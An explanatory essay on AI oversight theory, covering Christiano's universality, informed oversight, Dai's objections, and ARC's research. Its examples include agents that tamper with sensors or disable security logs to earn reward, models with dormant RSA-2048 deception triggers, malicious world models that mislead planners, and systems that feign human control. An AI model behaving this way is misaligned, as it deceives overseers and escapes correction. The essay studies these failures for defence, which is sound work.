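- The agent always prefers the action with the higher reward. Training rewards agents that score well, but this does not ensure that the resulting agent maximises reward.
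- Conditions do not change after training. An agent that behaves well under supervision may behave differently in a situation that never arose there, and the derivation does not cover this.
- The agent takes one action at a time. Christiano worked with this simplified case and noted that sequences of actions bring further complications.

The observer also learns only that a1 is better than the alternatives the agent considered, which may all be bad.

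An overseer that costs ten times as much per action as the agent is affordable only if it judges far fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. If it judges 10,000 actions out of a million, it adds a tenth to the agent's running costs. Christiano accepted this kind of overhead because he expected developers to lose far more by giving up training on rewards altogether.

These assumptions allow the search that Yudkowsky thought unavoidable. The agent can search without limit for a high reward, and the observer never has to follow the search as long as the overseer knows what the agent found. The derivation does not show that such an overseer can exist.

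### Why seeing everything is not enough

In iterated amplification, the overseer can see whatever the agent sees and has more computing power. In a 2019 exchange with Christiano, Dai asked why anything more was needed and suggested several simpler remedies.

The overseer could give a low rating to any action it does not understand. Christiano had already argued that this would rule out many useful actions, but Dai thought the loss would be temporary, since later rounds of amplification would produce an overseer that did understand them. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time a stronger overseer can understand those reasons, the agent may be proposing better actions that work for still more obscure reasons. He also doubted that anyone could separate the actions an overseer understands from those it does not, because every action has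 some consequences it understands and some it does not.

Dai then asked why the overseer could not just see that the action had worked. Christiano answered that the agent might know why the results only looked good, but he thought that reasoning from past success was too useful to give up. Dai pointed out that people who reason this way run the same risk without any AI agent. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try many defences, find one that makes the detector miss attacks, and use it more and more. The danger comes from selecting actions by a flawed test, whether a person or an AI does it. Christiano had conceded much the same earlier in the exchange, when he said that a powerful search is scary even if the overseer runs it.

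Dai next guessed that the agent has an advantage because it remembers its training, while the overseer starts fresh with each action. If so, trainers could give the overseer the training data. Christiano agreed that this might help, but he did not think it solved the problem. Training repeatedly adjusts the agent's parameters to make good actions more likely, which gives the agent an ability to reason about the world. The overseer can study the same data, but Christiano called it "very non-obvious" how to guarantee that its explicit procedure captures everything the agent learned.

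This seems to be the best argument for treating universality as a separate requirement. Two students can read the same books and learn different things, and the one who thinks longer does not always learn everything the other did. But Christiano explained why the guarantee is missing and did not demonstrate a failure. Another participant compared the agent to a lobbyist or a spy who gets a harmful plan past the authorities. Dai objected that lobbyists and spies have information the authorities lack, whereas this overseer has all the agent's inputs. The other participant agreed the analogy was imperfect and said the worry came mainly from having no good argument that things would go well.

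Dai also suggested making the agent explain its actions. Christiano thought this might not be enough, because the overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is bad, and because an agent may rely on complicated patterns in its training data that its explanation doesn't expose. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a scheme that rewards the agent with the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. This scheme can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. In the story example, suppose the bonus is at most 2 points. An original story with a full explanation earns 6 + 2 = 8. A stolen story earns 1 + 2 = 3 with an honest explanation, but 9 with no explanation.

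Saunders's alternative, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, applies Jeremy Bentham's principle that a less certain punishment must be more severe. If a detector catches one stolen story in a thousand, a penalty of 9,000 points is just enough to outweigh a reward of 9 for each of the 999 it misses. The detector can be very poor, but its chance of success must be above zero, and to set the penalty the trainers must know roughly what that chance is. It is hard to see how they could know this for the network defender, whose search favours exactly the actions that no detector picks up. The penalty also deters only an agent that knows its action is forbidden.

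The LessWrong copy of Arbital's article *informed oversight* discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thought process as well as its action. The overseer could then use all the agent's information, but only if it understood something about how the agent's mind is organised. The article describes the need for a more general solution that assumes little about that organisation, and universality is an attempt at one.

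Dai wondered why trainers should use rewards at all if the amplified overseer is good enough to imitate. Christiano did not see how a developer could stay competitive without rewards, unless they turned out to add nothing. He thought trainers would need informed oversight even with imitation, because a harmful optimiser might develop inside the imitator.

Dai raised a different difficulty in another discussion. An agent might think about a harmless topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training would reinforce the thought because it earned a high reward. The agent has no plan to deceive anyone, so an overseer who knows everything the agent knows may still find nothing wrong. The overseer would have to dominate the whole training process to cover this case.

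One reply was that training changes a model gradually, so the overseer could search back through earlier versions for the last one it could oversee properly and retrain from there. Dai was not sure training would always be gradual. People can sometimes see where a series of small improvements is heading and jump straight to the end, and he saw no reason a future training algorithm could not do the same.

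### A planner with a learned model of the world

In Christiano's second case, the search is explicit. Iterated amplification, or HCH, supplies a set of possible world models, which predict what will happen after each action, and a set of possible utility functions, which score the results. The developers then give both sets to an off-the-shelf planning algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search. This algorithm builds a tree of possible action sequences, explores promising branches more often, and uses the scores it finds to choose the next action.

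Search of this kind is known to be powerful. A forum user, danield, cited the abstract of the paper on MuZero, which combines tree search with a learned model and reached superhuman performance in a range of difficult domains without prior knowledge of how they worked. An overseer trying to compete with such systems could hardly ban planning. But we know where this search is and what it is maximising, so the safety of the system depends largely on the world models and the utility functions.

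The world models are a problem because a learner usually considers many candidates and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. One of them may be malicious, meaning that it contains a reasoner with goals of its own. Such a model could predict accurately for a long time to gain weight, then make a false prediction that steers the planner towards those goals. Its record would not reveal this beforehand, because if a malicious model and an honest one have made identical predictions so far, the evidence does not favour either, and their relative weights are the same as at the start.

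One of Christiano's two proposals for using universality against malicious models is to have HCH examine the candidates and remove the malicious ones. A malicious model knows what its goals are, so a universal HCH would know them too. The filter depends on some reasonable ascription crediting the reasoner inside the model with its real goals, and on HCH being free of harmful reasoning. In a comment under Hubinger's post on universality, Christiano said he expected the right definition to be usable both for informed oversight and for securing HCH.

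Alternatively, HCH could supply the prior, the candidates' weights before any evidence. A malicious model also has to predict the world, starting from some prior of its own. If HCH is universal, its prior is better than the malicious model's, so the malicious model should predict less well and lose influence. Suppose HCH's models together give each event that occurs a probability of 0.8, and the malicious model gives it 0.7. If they start with equal weight, the ratio of their weights is about 14 to 1 in favour of HCH's models after 20 events, and more than 600,000 to 1 after 100.

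This argument is weaker against a malicious model that copies the better predictions until one crucial decision. The model loses no weight before then, so the prior must have given it very little initially. The filter could still catch it, since copying good predictions does not hide its goals from an overseer that knows everything the model knows. Using the filter with the prior therefore works better than using the prior alone, although both assume the same property of HCH.

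### Finding happy humans in a physics simulation

Even with a perfectly honest world model, we still need a way to score its predictions. Suppose the model is a detailed simulation of physics, and the user wants people to be happy. The simulation contains the positions and movements of an enormous number of particles. It has no entries for humans or their happiness, so the utility function has to compute both from the particles.

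One way to avoid the problem is to have the model predict only what people would see, and to score those predictions. In March 2018, Christiano described a planner of this type as an example of the unsafe systems that safe ones would have to match. People rate sequences of actions and predicted observations, and a learned reward function predicts their ratings. He expected this planner to find sequences that look good without being good. Controlling a sensor is often easier than improving the world, because what reaches the sensor is far less constrained than the state of the world. The planner might also help an outside attacker tamper with the sensors, and that help would be very hard to spot among its actions.

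He also considered asking people to rate whether they were still in control instead of whether the outcome was good. But people can usually tell only whether they seem to be in control, so a planner that benefits from real control has a reason to take it while making it look as if people still have it.

A universal utility function would close this gap for the network defender. If a plan switches off the security logs, the world model has to represent that in some form to predict that no alarm will sound. The utility function would have access to all the information in the world model, including this fact, so it could give the plan a low score.

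Universality is therefore necessary, because any fact the model knows might affect how good an outcome is. Whether it is sufficient depends on what "know" means. If a simulation precise enough to determine everything about a person counts as knowing whether they are happy, then a universal overseer has to answer questions about happiness in plain English. That requires a bridging hypothesis, a translation from the simulation's quantities into human terms. But if the simulation knows only where the particles are, and whoever interprets them supplies the rest, then an overseer could satisfy the definition without knowing whether anyone in the simulation is happy.

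The answer also depends on whether people can achieve universality in practice, since a practical overseer has no perfect optimiser to find the translation. A planner may also score thousands of possible futures before each decision, far too many for a large team to examine, so it would have to use a fast learned copy of the team's judgement. If the copy gives a very high score to some bad outcome that never came up in training, the planner's search is liable to find that outcome, even if the team would have recognised it as bad.

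## A dormant trigger and a search stored in weights

The argument that a universal overseer gives trustworthy rewards depends on conditions staying the same after training. But training can leave an agent with a harmful response to a situation that never came up during training, and an overseer can miss that response even if it knows everything the agent knows.

### Waiting for two prime numbers

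RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as part of a factoring contest. It is the product of two large primes. Anyone who has the primes can check them almost instantly by multiplying them, but nobody had found them when Christiano used the number in a thought experiment. He imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the factors, and then behaves badly. Nobody can show it the factors during training, so it behaves well throughout. After deployment, somebody will probably publish them eventually.

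Suppose the agent that defends a computer network works this way. On an ordinary day it checks its input for the factors, does not find them, and protects the network. A universal overseer correctly gives this action a high reward because the network is safe, and the agent knows nothing about the action that the overseer has missed. As Shah explains, universality covers only what the agent currently knows, and the agent can't really be said to "know" that it will deceive anyone later. The rule is part of how the agent works, but the agent can follow it without having a belief about the future.

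By contrast, an agent that had decided to wait, and was behaving well as a cover, would know its own plan, so a universal overseer would know it too. Hubinger considers such agents in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research he did at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. An agent of this kind looks for any sign that training is over, and a date later than its training data might work as well as a factorisation. Hubinger also describes a model that isn't deceptive but would become so with more time to think. That model has no plan yet for the overseer to know about.

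### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Longer testing helps less than one might expect, even if a model misbehaves purely at random. Suppose we start with no idea how often it misbehaves, treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then watch it behave well n times in training. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next m uses is

m / (n + m + 1)

After a million good training steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and about 50% over the next million. This calculation assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in training. The RSA-2048 trigger breaks that assumption, so these figures are too optimistic.

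In adversarial training, trainers reward a second model, the adversary, for finding inputs on which the first model behaves unacceptably, and then train the first not to behave that way. Christiano wants a standard of acceptable behaviour that is enough for safety without making a hard task much harder to learn. The standard allows a model to make honest mistakes or do nothing useful.

The adversary could understand the RSA-2048 model perfectly and still fail, because it has to produce an input that contains the factors. A random guess at one of them has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of being right. Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe the input instead, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls such a description a pseudo-input. The overseer then examines the model to estimate what it would do on such an input, and the trainers penalise the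 model if the estimated behaviour is bad.

The adversary needs enough freedom to describe any real trigger. But if it can describe anything at all, it can propose "a situation in which the model kills everyone", and no model could behave acceptably in that. Christiano would restrict the descriptions. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* instead weights each description, α, by how likely it is to come true, and sets the penalty at the largest value of

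P(α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably | α)

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will publish the factors while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the situation is instead "the model kills everyone", the probability of misbehavior in that situation is 1, but an overseer with good reason to trust the model will think the situation itself has a probability close to 0. The penalty is then small, so no rule is needed to exclude that description. However, the overseer has to estimate both probabilities well, and cannot test the probability of misbehavior in a given situation by running the model on an example.

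An even harder trigger is a text that the hash function SHA-512 turns into 512 zeros. SHA-512 turns any text into a string of 512 bits in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. Some text probably produces all zeros, but nobody has proved it, so the adversary cannot even show that the trigger is possible.

One commenter suggested letting the adversary edit the model. If part of the network amounts to "if RSA-2048 is factored, do harm", a small edit would turn it into "do harm" and make the danger obvious. The commenter acknowledged that this test might also flag a safe model as dangerous if it can predict what a hostile opponent would do. Another participant replied that a network could implement the same rule in a scrambled form that no small edit would expose.

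Shah was sceptical of an earlier version of Christiano's proposal, but became significantly more optimistic once he understood that the interpretability tools are meant for an overseer whose abilities can grow with the model's, rather than for unaided people. He still thinks a guarantee would be hard to get, because adversarial training has to remove every vulnerability. One hope is that the training only has to find situations in which the model is working against people, which may be easier to recognise as a group. Shah expects experiments to provide evidence on this. But even if the method worked in every case tested, researchers could have missed a problem that appears only later, as the RSA-2048 trigger would.

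The overseer has one advantage in that it can reject a model without proving it dangerous. It can start out uncertain and approve a model only when it understands the model well enough to rule out hidden triggers, so an opaque model fails by default. For this to be useful, training must be able to find a capable model that is both safe and transparent enough for the overseer to verify its safety. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. If the most capable models are all opaque, a developer who insists on transparency will fall behind, just like one who rejects every particle accelerator design that nobody can follow.

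### A search that has already finished

In his post on the nuances of universality, Hubinger starts with a system that is deceiving its programmers. It has beliefs that it doesn't report, so an overseer who lacks them fails to dominate it. Suppose someone records in a table what this system would output for every possible input, then discards the system. The table gives the same harmful outputs, but it only looks up entries. If we can ascribe beliefs based only on what happens inside the table, we will find no deception, and an overseer could meet the definition while approving everything the table does.

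For example, a search might try millions of bit sequences and keep one that disables a network's security logs without setting off an alarm. The finished table contains the sequence and the situation in which to send it, but not the reason the search kept it, which the overseer needs to know.

A real AI is unlikely to be a giant lookup table, and Hubinger's more realistic worry is distillation. If a powerful amplified system produces a smaller model, that model may contain harmful responses the larger system found, even if it does no searching itself. Iterated amplification includes a distillation in every round, so this is a problem for the method's normal operation.

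Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate but the process that produced it may not be. An observer who sees only the table has no reason to think its entries are well informed, just as a program that always prints "heads" provides no evidence about a coin. An entry that a search kept after millions of trials carries information, but only because of the trials. So the overseer has to dominate the whole training process. *Towards formalizing universality* likewise treats selection among many computations as part of C.

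Hubinger suggests changing the definition instead, so that an ascription can take account of the beliefs of any system that helped create the model. He thinks the new definition is easy to write down but hard to satisfy. Even if researchers learned to read everything inside a finished network, they might not have a guarantee unless they could also read the process that trained it.

Either change works best when something in the process knew why it was choosing the harmful response. If a deceptive system wrote the table, an overseer who dominates that system learns of its plan. But a trigger could also arise by accident, because training doesn't select against a rule that never fires during training and so never affects the rewards. In that case, perhaps nothing at any stage knew what the rule would do. Dominating the whole training process might therefore leave the problem of the trigger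 unsolved, even though it would solve that of the table.

### The cost of overseeing the whole of training

Suppose an overseer needs twice as much compute as the computation it oversees, one run of the finished model takes 1 unit of compute, and training takes 10 billion. Overseeing the single run then takes 2 units, while overseeing training takes 20 billion. The developer has to oversee training only once, but doing so still triples the compute needed to produce the model.

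Judging only a small random sample of the agent's actions reduces the work of providing rewards, but it is harder to reduce the work that way here. A harmful entry could come from any part of training, and an overseer who skips that part may have no other way to learn why the entry is there. This is a reason to train the overseer alongside the model, as in the practical designs where debaters share the model's weights and activations throughout training.

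It would take less work to search back through earlier versions of the model and retrain from the last good one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests halving the range of versions at each step, which would take about 20 inspections for a million versions. But this works only if a problem stays visible once it has appeared, which would not be true of a model that learns to hide its trigger.

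The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, also plans to watch training, but for a different reason. One of its researchers explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no observer with realistic computing power can learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network could be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this by recording each new structure as training adds it to the weights.

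ARC would use these records to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, without needing an example of one, and then train the model to reduce the estimate. Its researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does, but the result holds on average over random weights. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of structure produced by training, according to the post. Even a good estimate might miss the RSA-2048 trigger, because any input distribution that people can construct without knowing the factors gives those factors an astronomically small probability. The estimated risk would then be astronomically small too.

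### What each overseer has to check in the next

The trigger and the table show that a search can produce dispositions, or ways of responding to future inputs, that nothing in the finished model knows about. This does not refute the claim that an overseer can know whatever a search has found out, but the overseer may still miss those dispositions. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests that the overseer needs to know more about the model than the model knows about itself. Even that requirement may be too weak for a dormant trigger, which the model may know nothing about.

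Wei Dai had found a related gap in Christiano's argument that safety carries over from one round of amplification to the next. Christiano wanted each agent to be guaranteed to perform well on average and never to optimise in ways that resist human correction. He argued that if an agent satisfies both guarantees, so does the team built from copies of it, and so does the next agent, which the trainers distil from that team.

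Dai objected to the last step. Distillation might introduce a harmful kind of optimisation, and the team has to notice it. A team that performs well on average could still miss an obscure case, and an agent that behaves well may not be able to recognise bad behaviour in another. He proposed a third guarantee, that each overseer can detect whether its successor violates the second guarantee or fails to satisfy this third one. The successor must also be a good inspector because it will help to inspect the agent after it, and a well-behaved agent that inspects badly could let a harmful one through.

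Christiano answered that inspection can be one of the tasks on which the team must perform well. About half the team's work would consist of many attempts to verify that the current agent is harmless. If the team fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests fail, but that doesn't mean the agent is dangerous on 10% of inputs. He hoped this would turn the team's good average performance at inspection into a worst-case guarantee for the agent.

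Dai pointed out that a limit on an inspector's total mistakes does not determine when they happen. If the limit leaves room for 1,000 more, the next 1,000 inspections could all be wrong. Christiano agreed, and said the trainers could run 1,001 inspections, which would probably still cost only a tiny fraction of what training does. They could also freeze an agent that seemed safe and inspect it for much longer.

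Repeating the inspection helps only if the inspector can learn the task. If training cannot produce an inspector that recognises a particular trigger, 1,001 inspections will miss it just as one would. Christiano accepted this condition, writing that "we are just screwed anyway" if the amplified team could not do the job at all. He also acknowledged that literally asking for an input on which the agent misbehaves would not work, and that finding a version of the question that does work was an important research goal.

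## Programs found by search: deduction, simulation and an unfamiliar method

Christiano's main test for a universal overseer is a computation C that searches for a program and then uses it. C starts with past questions and their answers. It tries programs until it finds one, f, that predicts those answers well, and then runs f on new questions. Training a neural network fits this description, and so does a team trying methods until one works because it cannot reason its way to a solution.

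*Towards formalizing universality* uses an image classifier as its example. C searches simple programs for a program f that labels the training pictures correctly, then runs f on a new picture. Perhaps f answers "dog" because it detected a curve that often appears in pictures of dogs. An ascription can then credit C with the belief that the new picture contains this curve. A more sophisticated f might make a long series of deductions about the scene.

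An overseer who ignores f will fail to dominate C, because f's record is a reason to believe its next label. Running f and repeating its answer would cover only the final label. C's beliefs also include f's intermediate conclusions, and f's record may be a reason to trust those too.

Christiano considered limiting the definition of universality to computations of this form. He kept it general partly because such a search can take place inside a larger computation, and partly because he saw no easy way to simplify the definition by restricting it.

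His examples differ in how f works, and he calls his discussion of them extremely informal. In each, HCH is the overseer and reasons as a Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises or lowers that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

### Deduction from learned axioms

In the simplest case, f takes the facts given with a question, adds some axioms of its own, and makes a few deductions. Christiano's examples of axioms are the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The ascription credits C with every statement that f deduces.

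If HCH can see the training data, it can follow the same deductions and work out how probable the axioms make that data. Suppose HCH initially gives the axiom about Bob's eyes a probability of 1 in 1,000, and what happened in each of 20 poker hands had a probability of 0.8 with the axiom and 0.5 without it. The evidence then favours the axiom by a factor of 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, which raises the odds that it is true to about 12 to 1. HCH can then apply the axiom to the next hand and reach the same conclusions as f.

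The weakest step is assuming that HCH can tell what the axioms mean. A program found by search may store a rule that symbol 17 makes symbol 4 more likely, and is unlikely to store a sentence about Bob. HCH can copy every deduction that uses this rule, but it won't learn that Bob is lying unless it works out that symbol 4 stands for a lie. Christiano notes that learned axioms could involve alien concepts, and that HCH would then have to do the same work as in his next case.

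### A room simulated atom by atom

Here f answers a question by setting up a physical situation, using a model of physics to predict how it will develop, and reading the answer off the result. HCH can compute the model's predictions too. If they match the past data, HCH can conclude that the model is accurate and use it to calculate the same physical states as f.

The states of a simulation may be only the positions and movements of atoms. Christiano imagines a simulation of every atom in a room that contains two people, Alice and Bob. Suppose someone asks f whether Alice will leave before noon, and f answers by checking where a certain cluster of atoms ends up. The simulation also includes the atoms in Alice's brain. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable ascription credits C with extensive beliefs about both people, which might include whether Alice plans to cheat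 Bob. HCH would then have to work out from the atoms whether she does.

To do this, HCH searches for a bridging hypothesis that translates atoms into facts about people. A translation becomes more probable if it explains facts that HCH has from elsewhere. For instance, it might map some pattern of atoms to "Alice is angry", and a recording from the room might have her shouting at those moments. A translation also becomes more probable if it fits what HCH knows about people in general, such as that Alice is in only one place at a time and usually remembers at noon what Bob told her at eleven. An arbitrary pairing of atoms with words would almost never pass these tests.

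Christiano hopes that finding the translation is not much harder than finding the physics. The search kept this model of physics because it helped to answer questions about people, so f must already contain part of the translation. In the example, f has to locate Alice to tell whether she has left, but it can do that without locating her intentions. This part of the translation therefore helps little with a plan that no past question was about. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. A wrong translation may also fit every fact that HCH can check, which is a central difficulty in training an AI to report what it knows.

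ARC later turned the hope about the compute required into a conjecture. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* first considers whether an explanation is always smaller than the model it explains. If so, a blind search would find the explanation at least as quickly as it found the model. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, is a counterexample. The rules take up perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation of a regularity in the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells.

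ARC's answer uses the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if the grid is big enough for them to appear often by chance. Someone who spends as much computation looking through random cells as the simulation spends running them should therefore find gliders too. So ARC conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. The conjecture allows more computation than Christiano's original hope did, since running Alice's room atom by atom would take an enormous amount. ARC had neither a strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

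### A forecast from a matrix

People already understand deduction and simulation, but Christiano chose the third program's method to seem alien. The program always answers the same kind of question, such as whether the stock market will rise today, by filling in a matrix, a square table of numbers.

Let X(0) be 1 if the market rises and 0 if it does not. The other rows and columns correspond to other uncertain statements, X(1), X(2) and so on. The entry in row i and column j is meant to be the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true, so each entry on the diagonal is the probability of a single statement. The program contains no such labels. It has only constraints on the numbers, including these:

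- If X(1) is certainly true, then X(1) and X(j) are both true whenever X(j) is. The entry for the pair must equal the entry for X(j) alone.
- If X(2) implies X(0), then both are true whenever X(2) is. The entry for the pair must equal the entry for X(2) alone.
- The matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the statements can have a negative expected square. This rules out, for example, giving two statements a probability of 0.1 each and their combination a probability of 0.5.

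Many matrices usually satisfy the constraints. The program chooses the one with the largest log determinant and outputs its top-left entry as the forecast. The determinant is a single number calculated from a square matrix. For a matrix with two rows, it is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Taking the logarithm does not change which matrix the program chooses.

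Suppose X(1) is known to be true and the program has no other information. If a is the unknown probability that the market rises, the top row of the matrix is a, a and the bottom row is a, 1. The determinant is

a × 1 − a × a = a − a²

This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and largest halfway between them, so the forecast is ½.

Now add X(2), the statement that the central bank will cut interest rates today. Suppose that X(2) has a probability of 0.8 and that a cut always makes the market rise. The matrix becomes:

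| | X(0): market rises | X(1): known fact | X(2): rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(0): market rises | a | a | 0.8 |
| X(1): known fact | a | 1 | 0.8 |
| X(2): rate cut | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Its determinant is

(1 − a)(0.8a − 0.64)

This is zero when a is 0.8 or 1, and its maximum is again halfway between, so the forecast is 0.9. That is sensible because there is an 80% chance of a cut that lifts the market, and the program treats the remaining 20% as a coin toss, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9.

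The method resembles one used in statistics. *Semidefinite Relaxations for Approximate Inference on Graphs with Cycles* (Jordan and Wainwright, 2003) estimates probabilities by maximising a log determinant. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the log determinant measures their joint uncertainty, so maximising it selects the most uncertain beliefs that the constraints allow. But statements that are true or false do not follow a bell curve. *Variational Inference on the Boolean Hypercube with the Quantum Entropy* (2024) points out that the bell-curve formula overstates the uncertainty even for independent variables. For example, it gives a fair coin about 1.25 bits of uncertainty, when the coin has 1.

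The error can change a forecast. Suppose two events each have a probability of ½, either would make the market rise, and nobody knows whether they are related. The least committed beliefs then give the market about an 85% chance of rising, but maximising the log determinant gives about 81%. So the theory behind the method is only a partial reason to trust it, and the other reasons have to come from experience. In Jordan and Wainwright's trials, their version matched or beat a standard algorithm, and did much better on some classes of problem. Christiano likewise expected that if his program worked well, this would be largely an empirical fact.

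### What the rows stand for and why to trust them

An overseer can easily learn that this program forecasts the market well, but learning anything from the rest of the matrix is harder. Suppose row 3 stands for the statement that a large bank is about to fail, and the program gives that statement a probability of 0.7. The overseer sees only a diagonal entry of 0.7 in row 3. It has to discover that the row is about a bank failure, and then decide whether to believe the number.

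The argument about least committed beliefs might help with the decision, but Christiano doesn't think the overseer can count on having it. The search could find the program without finding the argument, which might be much harder to find. A version of the argument that people could follow might also be much longer than the program, so even perfect debaters would need a longer debate to present it. He therefore wants the overseer to infer from the method's success that it works.

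The overseer first observes that the program's forecasts are good. This hypothesis is complicated, because stating it in full means describing the whole program. Christiano assumes that complicated hypotheses start out improbable, so the overseer has a reason to look for a simpler one. The right labels for the rows could provide it. The constraints are otherwise a long list of arbitrary rules about numbers, but given the labels, many of them follow from things the overseer already knows, such as that a rate cut lifts the market.

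Suppose each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its initial probability. If a program has 500 constraints and each takes 20 bits to state, listing them takes 10,000 bits. If labels for 100 rows take 40 bits each and account for all the constraints, the labels take only 4,000 bits, so the overseer would overwhelmingly favour them.

It still has to explain why the forecasts are accurate, and Christiano compares two explanations that both use the labels:

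- (a) If you take the constraints that the labels imply and maximise the log determinant, the resulting matrix makes good predictions.
- (b) Under these labels, matrices with a higher log determinant describe the real world.

Under explanation (b), the program respects the constraints because they are true of the world, and it forecasts well because maximising the log determinant brings the matrix closer to the world. Explanation (a) needs a separate claim for each of these facts, so their occurring together looks like a coincidence. Christiano hopes that (b) is therefore simpler. If it is 20 bits shorter, it starts out about a million times as probable as (a). Explanation (b) also applies to the whole matrix, so an overseer who accepts it has a reason to take the 0.7 seriously.

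The weakest step is the claim that (b) is simpler. Both explanations fit the program's record on the market equally well, so further accurate forecasts of the market will not distinguish between them. Evidence about other rows could, for instance if large banks later failed about as often as the program implied. But if the row stands for a plan to disable the overseer, that evidence may come too late. Until then, the choice depends on which explanation is shorter, which can vary with the language the overseer states them in.

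Christiano hopes that (b) wins exactly when people would, on reflection, believe that the matrix captures reality. If people would be unsure, he hopes the overseer will be unsure too. He doesn't show that simplicity and considered judgement agree in this way, and he describes the discussion as "pretty speculative". He concedes that he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers this setting. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from their hypotheses, but the overseer is trying to work out what a known calculation implies. He was optimistic because the argument matched his intuitions about how a reasonable Bayesian should think.

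### A process that designs another process

In the last case, C contains a process f that designs a new process, g, which may have no record of success to learn from. People often trust a program they have just written after modest testing, because they have a reason to think it will work. Similarly, Christiano would trust an automated mathematician whose proofs all pass a proof checker, whatever its past results. A trained agent might also reason that a new strategy will work and adopt it with little or no testing.

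An observer in this position trusts g because they trust f and f trusts g. If the overseer already dominates f, and f has a good reason to expect g to work, then the overseer knows that reason. For example, suppose f designs a fast program to predict bank failures, and has it skip small banks because f has worked out that their failures rarely spread. An overseer who knows this will not take the lack of a warning about a small bank as a sign that the bank is safe.

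Understanding g is then the original problem again, except that the overseer now starts from what the observer knows plus what f knows. Christiano thinks a method that made the overseer universal before will probably still work, unless it depended closely on what the observer knew at the start.

This route is weakest when f has no good reason to trust g, or only a reason of the kind that caused trouble in the matrix case. Mathematical logic limits how good the reason can be. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, in which Yudkowsky reported Christiano's approach to the problem in 2013, explains that a mathematical system can, roughly speaking, prove the soundness only of weaker systems. If f accepts only designs that it can prove sound, it cannot build a successor that trusts as much mathematics as f does. So f may have to accept evidence weaker than proof. If it chose g because g did well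 in trials, an overseer who knows everything f knows has only g's record as evidence.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises a related difficulty in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). People often explain events by someone's competence and goals. For example, they expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Matolcsi thinks this kind of explanation is dangerous when an AI designs another AI or hires people to do a task, because "it is competent and wants this result" is equally true whether the AI gets the result honestly or just makes it look as if it did.

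In its 2026 reply, ARC agreed that the designing AI (f) will also be uncertain whether the new AI (g) is aligned, and offered no guarantee that f will solve the problem. An overseer who knows everything f knows would then be just as uncertain about g, and would have to understand g directly.

### Methods that just work

In 2019 Christiano was tentatively optimistic about agents that design agents. He was much more worried about opaque programs that "just work", which the matrix represents. He chose the matrix because people can give a kind of argument for it, but a human judge in a debate could easily seem universal without knowing that argument. He used this example to think about methods that have no such argument, since he did not expect every good way of reasoning to have a clean, understandable justification.

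Shimi, who is sympathetic to Christiano's case for requiring an overseer to understand opaque programs, thinks the case depends on a conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. He believes the conjecture, but wanted to make the dependence explicit. In his treatment of the matrix, Christiano tries to avoid relying on the conjecture by never requiring the overseer to learn why maximising a log determinant should work.

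He avoids only part of it, however. The overseer still needs labels and a statement about the world that are together simpler than the bare claim that the program predicts well, though it doesn't need a justification for the method. If a program's success has no such description, (b) has no advantage and the overseer learns nothing about the other rows. Shimi's conjecture seems right about what the argument requires, as long as "explanation" covers a short description of what is true as well as an account of why.

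ARC has since stated a precise conjecture related to this one. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) considers reversible circuits that map strings of 3n bits to strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly one chance in a thousand of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should do this for about a thousand inputs. If a circuit never does it, that would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something in its structure prevents it. The paper conjectures that every such circuit has a fairly short piece of advice that lets an efficient checker recognise it as special, while for all but a small fraction of random circuits, no advice would make the checker accept.

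Matolcsi finds the general principle dubious, though somewhat plausible. He worries more about facts that have no explanation inside a program. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. If researchers accept this as a brute fact, they need some reason not to accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact too. Explanation (a) has the same fault, because it assumes the program's accuracy without explaining it.

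In its 2026 reply, ARC distinguishes facts it expects to explain from brute facts more sharply than its researchers did when Matolcsi worked there. They now expect to explain everything in a purely computational system and to treat only facts about the data as brute. For example, they think they should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a number of games. Among facts about the data, they prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC is still comparing simplicity, as Christiano did with (a) and (b), and has yet to show that this works for real-world data.

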